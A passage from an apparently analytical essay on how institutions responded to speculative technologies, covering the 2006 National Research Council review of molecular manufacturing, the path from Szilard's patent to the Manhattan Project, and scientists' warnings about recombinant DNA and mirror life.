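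The committee could easily answer the Act's question about self-assembly. As the National Research Council reported, manufacturers already use self-assembly every day to make semi-permeable membranes and simple medical sensors, so it is plainly feasible. Although the Act did not require it, the committee "elected to address in addition a broader question", whether manufacturing systems could build complex things out of many components with molecular precision. This restored much of what Congress had taken out.

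Self-assembly alone is not enough for molecular manufacturing because it has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of joining wrongly, an object with n parts has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of being perfect. That is about 90% for 1,000 parts, but only about one in 22,000 for 100,000 parts. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by sorting, checking and purifying the parts at each stage.

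The committee also described experiments that came closer to Drexler's aims. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used an electrical current from a very sharp tip to knock off chosen atoms. In 2004 scientists in Australia used the same method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevents patterning a surface atom by atom. If the smallest features in chip factories kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. But these experiments were slow and very difficult, and patterning a surface falls far short of building a solid object.

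The discussion of molecular manufacturing takes up four pages, by Open Philanthropy's count, and the last contains only notes. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once made, but not how to make it, and the tools for making it did not exist.

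The committee therefore placed the work outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering, in a tradition of visionary analysis. Its other examples were Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and the study of "space elevators", cables that would reach into orbit. The comparison is apt but leaves the question open, since rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while the space elevator had still not been built.

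The committee concluded that theorists could calculate a molecular factory's range of chemical reactions, error rate, speed and energy efficiency, but that these quantities "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Together they would determine whether the factory was useful. The committee also could not predict which line of research would work best, and it advised funders to support investigators who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models.

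This was a sensible answer, because measuring an error rate requires building something and counting the errors. The committee's chapter does not work through Drexler's calculations. Some of his supporters have emphasized that the committee did not point to any specific flaw in them, but that is only weak evidence that they are correct.

The advice was weakened by its lack of a named agency, funding amount or first experiment, and by its placement in the last lines of the last chapter. The House committee's bill had asked for a research agenda, which would have required the experts to supply those details. The advocates were still pleased, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* treated the chapter as the most important part of the volume. In 2015 Open Philanthropy still found no focused effort to develop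 the technology, although the initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion that year.

Congress had named self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence in the law as subjects for the safety study, but the committee concentrated on health, safety and the environment. In the preface to the National Research Council report, the members wrote that assessing the more "futuristic" subjects would be "premature and speculative at best", and that they would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". They had a point, because nobody can write useful standards for a machine that has no design. But telling a real risk from a perceived one takes some assessment, and they set these subjects aside without doing it.

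### The Royal Society's shorter answer

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been much more dismissive of the same proposal in their 2004 report on nanotechnology as a whole. They had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed literature, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in developing them.

Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the British report discuss molecular manufacturing. Those pages cite the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. They also seem to be about the assemblers Drexler described in 1986, not the factories he described in 1992.

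Both academies had almost the same evidence, a body of theory with no demonstration. The British experts thought the lack of a demonstration was a reason to drop the subject, while the Americans thought it justified experiments. The Americans reached this milder view with a sceptic, Whitesides, among the twelve reviewers of their draft. Mainstream scientists' lack of interest was also poor evidence about what physics allows, particularly since the subject had already become a target for ridicule. The British position was still reasonable advice to a regulator in 2004, because companies were already selling products containing nanoparticles and nobody was close to selling a molecular factory.

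### Why the field did not grow

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of molecular manufacturing were partly responsible for their own isolation. They sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and the press coverage annoyed chemists, some of whom wrongly assumed that it had brought in large sums of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of chemistry, which could have supplied them with recruits and grants. Chemists responded with boundary work, as physicists did over cold fusion. Drexler had almost no part in the federal initiative, whose managers preferred more feasible research.

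Muehlhauser sees the same pattern in cryonics. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonics practitioners out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

He is very unsure that any of this made much difference, and his other cases give more reason for doubt. Bioethicists annoyed many American doctors in the 1970s by claiming authority over medical ethics. They still succeeded, because doctors had neglected the subject and government commissions and courts needed answers. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that replied to a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Philanthropists and other early funders had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the field.

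The scholars who brought economics into American law schools were hardly more tactful than the advocates of molecular manufacturing. A colleague recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining that everyone in it was completely wrong. Family lawyers would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Even so, the approach was joining the mainstream of legal scholarship by the 1980s. Its scholars could write a publishable paper in days, and conservative foundations paid for their posts. A field seems able to survive rudeness if it can quickly produce work that neighbouring fields have to answer. Molecular manufacturing could not, so it needed the goodwill of chemists much more.

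Muehlhauser's account also oversimplifies the order of events. Drexler published his scientific paper five years before his popular book. But his technical book came out six years after the popular one, and by then many scientists had made up their minds.

Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, puts more weight on fear among those who ran and funded nanotechnology. In his view, talk of grey goo threatened public support for the whole subject, which gave them a motive to declare the dangerous version impossible. Smalley's complaint about frightened children fits this explanation, as does the House debate of 7 May 2003. In that debate, Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said some concerns belonged "more in the realm of science fiction" and warned that public distrust had already harmed nuclear power and genetically modified food (*Congressional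 Record*, 2003).

Fear of bad publicity may well have hardened attitudes after 2000, but it cannot explain attitudes during the 14 years between *Engines of Creation* and Joy's essay. Officials had planned the initiative around materials and electronics before the essay appeared. Hall wanted more research on the possible harms, and the House passed the bill that day, with the molecular manufacturing study in it, by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary from the National Institutes of Health.

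The remaining explanation is that the idea was too weak to support a field. Smalley thought it was impossible. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, was more moderate. He told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is so hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble finding money. He also disputes the common complaint that scientists ignored Drexler's programme, because he thinks much ordinary laboratory work on nanoscale objects bears directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*.

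DNA nanotechnology is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with molecular manufacturing. It too began in the early 1980s with one determined man, Ned Seeman, who wanted to build structures out of molecules. Seeman spent about 20 years in the laboratory making DNA objects that impressed other chemists but had no practical use. By the early 2000s the methods were good enough for others to join in, and the field became self-sustaining. RNA vaccines also had a reputation problem. Animals died in early trials and funders decided the approach was a dead end, but two scientists worked on the safety problem for around a decade until they solved it. Unlike Drexler, who had only calculations to offer doubters, Seeman and the vaccine researchers could show them new experimental results.

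Molecular manufacturing therefore failed to become a field mainly because researchers had nothing they could yet build. This explains the lack of prototypes and some of the hostility, since chemists had no results to weigh against the claims in the newspapers. The quarrel probably made things worse by deterring the people best able to attempt a first experiment. The idea could still be correct, because a proposal can fail to become a field when its first useful step is impossible with the tools of its time. The 2006 committee said roughly this about molecular manufacturing.

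### The technical question since 2015

By 2015 the argument had moved away from single atoms. That August, Drexler (2015) gave the keynote at a US Department of Energy workshop, a sign that some officials were willing to listen. He proposed starting with a kind of 3D printer built from self-assembling biological molecules and working in liquid. Pulses of light would drive small motors that move the printer's head in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen spot the head would remove a protective chemical group so that a building block from the liquid could attach there.

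Such a printer could not do what *Nanosystems* describes, because its parts would be too soft to hold small molecules steady against thermal motion. Drexler sees it as a first generation that would help build stiffer machines. Jones cannot see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he told Open Philanthropy that he could not rule it out. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, preferred to work with hard surfaces and sharp tips from the start, but expected the method to suit only a limited range of materials. Jones guessed that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is roughly a tenth of what the federal initiative received in 2015 alone.

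Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade to develop, given heavy investment and agreement on a path. The other three experts it consulted expected it to take much longer. Most thought that close observers would see the technology coming, unless a government developed it in secret.

Neither of Drexler and Phoenix's conditions seems to have been met. In 2023 the Foresight Institute (2023) brought researchers, entrepreneurs and funders together to return to what it called the original vision of nanotechnology. They were still drawing up a shortlist of designs, which included a molecular 3D printer, molecular building bricks, and assembly with the tip of a scanning microscope. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) focused on the laboratories and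 equipment that American researchers share. In 2015 Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of molecular manufacturing, and none appears to have emerged since.

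## How governments commit to a new technology: the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1942

Unlike advocates of molecular manufacturing, who had to build a research field from nothing, advocates of the atomic bomb already had nuclear physics, but they needed money and labour on a scale that only a government could supply. In 1933 the bomb was one man's speculation. At its peak in June 1944, the American project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand living in the country, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

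### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the neutron chain reaction in 1934. To keep it secret he had to assign it to the government, and in 1936 he gave it to the Admiralty. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard also expected a secret military patent to reach technical and security officials. He hoped one of them would pay for experiments, but none did.

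The officials had little evidence by which to judge the patent. It described what would follow if some nuclear process absorbed one neutron and released more than one, but nobody knew of such a process. Szilard imagined a neutron making an atom radioactive so that it released more neutrons, which is a different process from fission. Some of his schemes relied on clusters of neutrons that are in fact unstable. He proposed to bombard one material after another, starting with iridium, which is fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea workable.

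A search would have cost little and the possible gain was enormous, so it might still have been worth funding, by the same reasoning that applies to cold fusion. But it could easily have failed. Enrico Fermi's group, who were far better experimenters than Szilard, split uranium that same year without realising it. Nobody knew of a reaction that could make Szilard's idea work until five of the nine years between the idea and the American commitment had passed, and it would be unfair to blame governments for those five years.

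### The president's committee

Physicists learned of fission in January 1939, and within about a week Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California had each thought of a chain reaction. The first approach to the American government came in March, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives. They asked Fermi to keep them informed, according to the government's official history (Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, 1945).

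Szilard turned to a more prominent messenger, Albert Einstein, who signed a letter Szilard had drafted to President Franklin Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs. Alexander Sachs, who had access to the president, took the matter to him that autumn. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt wrote back to Einstein on 19 October that he had set up a committee. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, with one officer from the Army and one from the Navy.

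A private warning had led to an official study in less than three months. The committee reported on 1 November that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. Progress then slowed. According to Smyth, the first transfer of money, $6,000, appears in a memo of February 1940. The committee next met in April, but made no definite recommendations because a measurement was still under way. In June a group of advisers proposed about $140,000 of work, and a $40,000 contract for part of this work began in November. A year later, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects costing about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

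The Uranium Committee had competent members and access to the president, but it lacked money, and nobody had asked it how much material a bomb would need. Most of the American work instead addressed whether ordinary uranium mixed with graphite could sustain a slow chain reaction, the principle of a reactor. Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, led an outside review in the spring of 1941. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* lists scattering radioactive material over enemy territory first among the military uses.

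### The golf ball

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls asked that question in Birmingham early in 1940. Both were refugees from the Nazis, and Frisch had helped explain fission a year earlier.

A chain reaction dies out in a small lump of uranium because too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the reaction can sustain itself. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of the critical mass of 44 tonnes, or 13 if a surrounding material reflected neutrons. Ord takes this as a figure for uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. It seems to have been for ordinary uranium, since *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) presents using uranium-235 alone as a new idea of Frisch's, who asked Peierls what would happen if they considered "only its lighter isotope".

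The technical half of Frisch and Peierls's *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* gives their answer. On average a neutron travels a distance L before it splits a nucleus:

L = 1 / (N × σ)

Here N is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ, the fission cross-section, is the target area that each nucleus presents. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, N is about 3.8 × 10²². They guessed that σ was 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which makes L 2.6 centimetres. Using a formula Peierls had worked out in 1939 and a value of 2.3 new neutrons per fission, they calculated a critical radius of 0.8 × L, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius is about the size of a golf ball and weighs 600 grams. They suggested a bomb of about a kilogram.

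They also explained why such a bomb would explode. Earlier schemes slowed the neutrons down with water, which made fission more likely but left about a ten-thousandth of a second between fissions. The uranium would heat up and fly apart after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would cause the fissions, and their number would more than double every four billionths of a second. It takes about 80 doublings to split every nucleus in a kilogram, so the reaction could finish in less than a millionth of a second.

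The critical mass mattered because uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common form and extremely hard to separate from it. The cost of a bomb was roughly the mass required multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and both figures were very uncertain. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day. Such a plant would yield enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days, but would need more than 270 years to produce enough for a ten-tonne bomb.

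### A useful mistake

The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, or about 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, attributes the error to too large a fission cross-section. The critical mass depends on the cube of L, so even a modest error in the cross-section has a large effect. According to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), the memorandum's cross-section was twenty times the value physicists already knew.

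If the two men had put the known value into the same formula, L would have been twenty times longer and the mass 8,000 times greater, nearly five tonnes, and they might well have dropped the matter. That answer would also have been wrong, because they had ignored scattering. Neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them stay inside the sphere longer, which reduces the amount of uranium needed. The two errors had opposite effects on the estimated mass, and the larger one happened to make a bomb look easy.

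Marcus Oliphant, who had hired Frisch and Peierls, passed their memorandum to Henry Tizard, head of a government committee on air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to investigate, later known as the MAUD Committee. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that one member, James Chadwick, soon saw that the memorandum assumed a cross-section far above an American measurement, so its estimate of the critical mass had to be too low. Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee because they were refugees, but Thomson took them on as consultants.

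The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in July that it had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would make a bomb as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost around £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since even the smallest possible bomb would need a huge investment, but it still recommended giving the work the highest priority.

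The report gave a mass, a cost and a date for a bomb, but it still had to reach someone who could act on it to count as a serious assessment. Britain could not easily build a bomb alone because German bombing and a shortage of money made it impractical to build the plants at home, as Nagamiya (2026) explains in *The Atomic Bomb*.

### Who read the MAUD report

In the usual version of the story, Briggs received the report in Washington and put it away without showing it to his scientists. The British heard nothing and wondered why. Oliphant, who was in the United States in the late summer of 1941, found out what had happened and took the British results to Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley. Lawrence then campaigned for a larger programme. Szilard later said that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant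 one of the first.

The story is true of Briggs's committee but not of Washington as a whole. The two most important readers, Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant, had the British conclusions before Oliphant persuaded anyone. Bush, who oversaw American war research, received a draft in July through his organisation's London office, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. Smyth confirms that both men saw a draft that summer, and that Thomson gave Conant the official version on 3 October.

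Oliphant still made a difference. The scientists who could have judged the report had not seen it, and Bush had just received a disappointing second review from the National Academy of Sciences. By September, Lawrence and Compton were urging Conant to order a third, and various physicists were telling Bush that the work should go faster. In his official account, Smyth mentions Oliphant's visit only as one of many informal discussions, while Ord and Wellerstein give him far more credit. Because Bush already had a draft of the report, Oliphant probably saved the project months rather than rescuing it, though nobody can show how long Bush would have waited without the pressure.

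Ord lists Bush with Briggs among the people who held the programme back, while Wellerstein considers Bush probably the most important person in getting it started. They could both be right, because Bush spent a year paying for small experiments and asking for reviews, then moved very quickly once he had a proposal from people he trusted.

### From a report to a factory

Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, without waiting for the third review. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The review arrived a month later. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated the mass needed for a bomb at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a very wide range that included the correct value, and expected bombs in three or four years if the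 country made every effort.

| When | Source of the estimate | Uranium-235 needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg critical mass, 1 kg bomb | Not given |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 11 kg | $20 million for a plant |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg | $80 million to $130 million |
| Late 1942 | Vannevar Bush | Not given | $400 million |
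| Outcome in 1945 | Ord, Reed | 46 kg critical mass; 64 kg of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb | $1.8 billion, including the plutonium bomb |

Estimates of mass improved quickly, but cost estimates stayed far too low. Roosevelt might have agreed to the true cost, about nine days of American war spending, but a peacetime president would have found it much harder to do so.

Several events could count as the moment the United States committed to the bomb. Bush's reorganisation was announced to the uranium scientists just before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Roosevelt gave a tentative go-ahead on 19 January 1942 and approved full production on 28 December. The Department of Energy concludes that "no single decision" created the project. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the work received the highest priority for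 supplies. By his count, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before that month and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

Spending began to climb steeply soon after the MAUD report, well before Groves took charge. If the government had approved only about $300,000 of projects by November 1941, nearly all of the $15 million spent in those first three years must have come in the last ten months. Ord's comparison obscures this increase by making the whole period look uniformly slow.

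### Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

The German government was the first to act. On 29 April 1939, a week after Joliot-Curie's team published evidence that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, German officials met in secret, and the war office started a project. By April 1942, German physicists had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany could have afforded a large programme, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

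In the spring of 1942, a report to German Army Ordnance put the critical mass for a bomb at 10 to 100 kilograms, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). American reviewers had given almost the same range a few months earlier. The report seems to conflict with Ord's view that the Germans probably never considered a bomb using fast neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, was less consistent about the amount needed. He doubted the news of Hiroshima because he couldn't imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235, and Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms. Heisenberg later recognised that the physicists could have used the 1942 reactor result to argue for a much larger effort. They never made that argument, and the project lost priority.

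German physicists had also measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and decided that it would not work in a reactor. They therefore depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The graphite error lasted until the end of the war, whereas Chadwick and others soon corrected Frisch and Peierls's over-optimistic estimate. Researchers check an optimistic estimate before they spend more, but after a pessimistic one they turn to something else and have no reason to repeat the measurement.

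The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and its physicists worked out independently that a bomb required fast neutrons. The government put the work aside when Germany invaded in 1941. It restarted the programme in 1943 with about 20 scientists, encouraged by what its spies had learned abroad, and enlarged it after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. Japan began in 1941 and soon had about 100 researchers, but like the Soviet Union it was short of uranium.

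### Kingdon's three conditions

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers one way to explain these differences. Kingdon concludes that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. In his account, the three develop largely independently, and the proposals that survive tend to be those that look technically feasible and affordable. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur can attach a proposal to a problem while politicians are receptive, before the window closes.

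The British and American cases fit Kingdon's model well. In 1934 Szilard had no workable proposal, and few officials saw the problem. In 1939 Roosevelt accepted that a German bomb would be a grave danger and was willing to act, but Szilard and his allies could offer him only a list of experiments, so experiments were all he got. The MAUD Committee later supplied a proposal with a price and a date, and Roosevelt agreed to expand the work within three months of Bush receiving it. Oliphant, Lawrence and Bush all acted as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do.

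Pearl Harbor was a late policy window, because Roosevelt had already agreed to a broader programme and Bush had already reorganised it. The attack changed the funding, which became much simpler to find once the country was at war, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. War does not always help, however. The invasion of the Soviet Union made its need for weapons desperate, but also made a weapon several years away seem a luxury.

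Germany is hard to fit to Kingdon's model. It had a war, an interested army and, by 1942, an estimate as good as the American one, yet it did not commit. A defender of Kingdon can answer that nobody there pressed the case as Lawrence did. This is probably true, but a historian can nearly always find a missing proposal, moment or advocate afterwards, so the model is easily made to fit failures. It could predict outcomes only if someone judged all three conditions before knowing the result.

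Kingdon also built his model on health and transport policy in an open democracy, where pressure groups and voters take part. Roosevelt confined discussion of uranium policy to six men, including himself. Because the decision was so secret, the political conditions depended largely on whether the president was persuaded, and a single trusted adviser could have as much influence as a lobby.

### How much Szilard achieved

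Katja Grace examined the popular account in which the government eventually heeded Szilard's predictions about the atomic bomb. She did so for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. He had more success persuading other physicists to withhold results, which probably slowed the Germans a little. Einstein's letter, with which popular histories often start the Manhattan Project, led to Briggs's committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb.

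Wellerstein went further, telling Grace that without the letter some other part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have formed a similar committee, and that the bomb would have arrived at about the same time. Ord, by contrast, credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved. They disagree partly about what counts as involvement. Szilard did a great deal to start the small programme of 1939, but the large one of 1942 grew mainly out of British work. The early committee helped by paying for the graphite measurements behind the first reactor and keeping several good physicists from drifting to other war work. It may also have done some harm, because once a subject has an official committee, everyone else can assume that someone is dealing with it, and the MAUD report stalled in Briggs's office.

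*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of these works warn that this history is a single case with a biased record, and that nobody can test how it would have gone without Szilard or Oliphant. Critics of the analogy add that the bomb is one narrow kind of weapon that states controlled from early on, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that such differences can be informative, because they can help explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

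Ord regards the five wartime programmes as something of a natural experiment, which would provide more than one case to learn from, but they were not very independent. All five began from the same published discovery, the British told the Americans how to make a bomb work, and the Soviet government learned from both. All five also pursued something that turned out to be possible. The officials who expanded fusion research after the false report of 1951 acted on much the same fear of a rival as Roosevelt had. Comparing the bomb programmes can show what led governments to commit to a sound idea, but not how often the same kind of persuasion works for an unsound one.

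## When researchers warn about their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice told officials and funders that some of their own experiments should not go ahead, whereas Szilard and his allies asked the American government for money to build something. In the 1970s the biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In the 2020s they worried about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of known life. Each time, government restrictions followed within three years.

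Warnings from researchers about their own work are harder to dismiss than warnings from most outsiders. Officials usually check an alarming claim with an expert in the field, and here the experts are the ones making it. They know the work well enough to say which experiments worry them and which do not. Biologists who ask for a pause on their own research may lose papers and grants, so listeners have less reason to suspect them of self-interest than the physicists who vouched for the safety of Brookhaven's collider.

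Only a few cases support this argument, and people remember them because the warnings worked. Insiders may also gain by speaking first, since they can then shape the rules.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, then postponed the experiment.

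Two years later the technique had become much easier. In June 1973, researchers at a Gordon Conference in New Hampshire, one of a series of small scientific meetings, heard that a team in California had joined pieces of DNA and got bacteria to copy them. Most of those present voted to send a letter alerting the National Academy of Sciences, and a narrower majority voted to make it public. The letter appeared in *Science* that September. In it, the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the academy to set up a committee on the possible hazards.

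The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in the spring of 1974. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes one of them, the biologist David Baltimore, recalling experiments "we didn't want to see … done at all". That July, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and adding DNA from animal viruses. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the California experiments. They had no power to enforce the pause, but most scientists observed it.

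In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would stay off limits.

Asilomar has become a model of scientists governing themselves, but the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. According to Campos, the participants began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

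In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid.

### Objections to Asilomar

The organisers kept the agenda narrow, and Baltimore told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. This helped them finish in four days, because they could hope to agree on laboratory safety. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, since the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare, though a meeting of biologists probably could not have stopped it.

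The public was also missing from Asilomar, where almost everyone worked in the life sciences, though the experiments would take place in ordinary laboratories in the middle of cities. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. The city then set up a review board, which met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, and threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules. The resulting ordinance, passed in February 1977, went further than the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places held their own debates.

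Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which Issues in Science and Technology credits to the trust that residents and scientists built during these negotiations. With Harvard and MIT in the city, the industry might have grown there anyway, but the stricter rules did not drive it away.

Another complaint is that the danger was imaginary. *Mirror Life*, a commentary on the later controversy, summarises an essay by the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus, who argues that the disasters people feared from recombinant DNA never came, but the benefits did. Researchers tested some of the fears, and in 1979 an NIH team reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than in its natural form. NIH relaxed its rules around that time and kept relaxing them, and no epidemic followed. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the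 whole affair.

For most of the experiments that NIH restricted, then, the warning was close to a false alarm. It caused fairly little disruption, since the general pause lasted about seven months and the more burdensome precautions were reduced as evidence came in. Nobody had that evidence in 1974, and scientists could later gather it because they were allowed to run the experiments under containment.

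### How mirror life became a worry

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. Its DNA is right-handed, and it makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

The first warning came in 1992, after chemists made a mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University remarked briefly that a mirror organism that escaped from a laboratory would be immune to attack by ordinary life. A 2010 article in *Wired* raised the danger again. Although the Purdue chemists had scientific standing, biologists did not investigate the danger because mirror organisms seemed such a remote prospect.

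By 2019 mirror bacteria had become an attractive goal. In February about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder. They hoped mirror bacteria would make long-lasting drugs and shed light on the origin of life. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, told Ornes that everybody "thought this was cool". That year NSF made two awards for work towards mirror cells, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University. The awards totalled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

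Glass now thinks the people at the workshop each knew only part of the relevant science. Chemists had not followed the progress towards artificial cells, and biologists had not noticed how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. No immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended.

The suggestion to examine the risks of mirror life came from outside this circle, from someone at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had earlier looked into molecular manufacturing. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study these and other biological risks. Esvelt grew more worried as he read, but he was not an expert in all the sciences involved. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them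 could show that the concerns were unfounded.

Relman, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jack Szostak and a growing group of researchers then asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect and grab an invader using molecules that are themselves left- or right-handed. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 NSF money, was also persuaded and said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

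On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published an article in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked scientists to stop work aimed at mirror life and funders to commit to not supporting it. Those who wrote the report included 16 members of national academies and several people who had led the effort to create mirror organisms, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

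These insiders' standing helps explain why the warning spread so quickly after 2022. But it began when a funder outside the field paid someone to ask the question, much as Pollack had raised it with Berg in 1971. People who hope to build something may be badly placed to notice its dangers, even if their warnings are the most convincing once they do.

### The dispute over the danger

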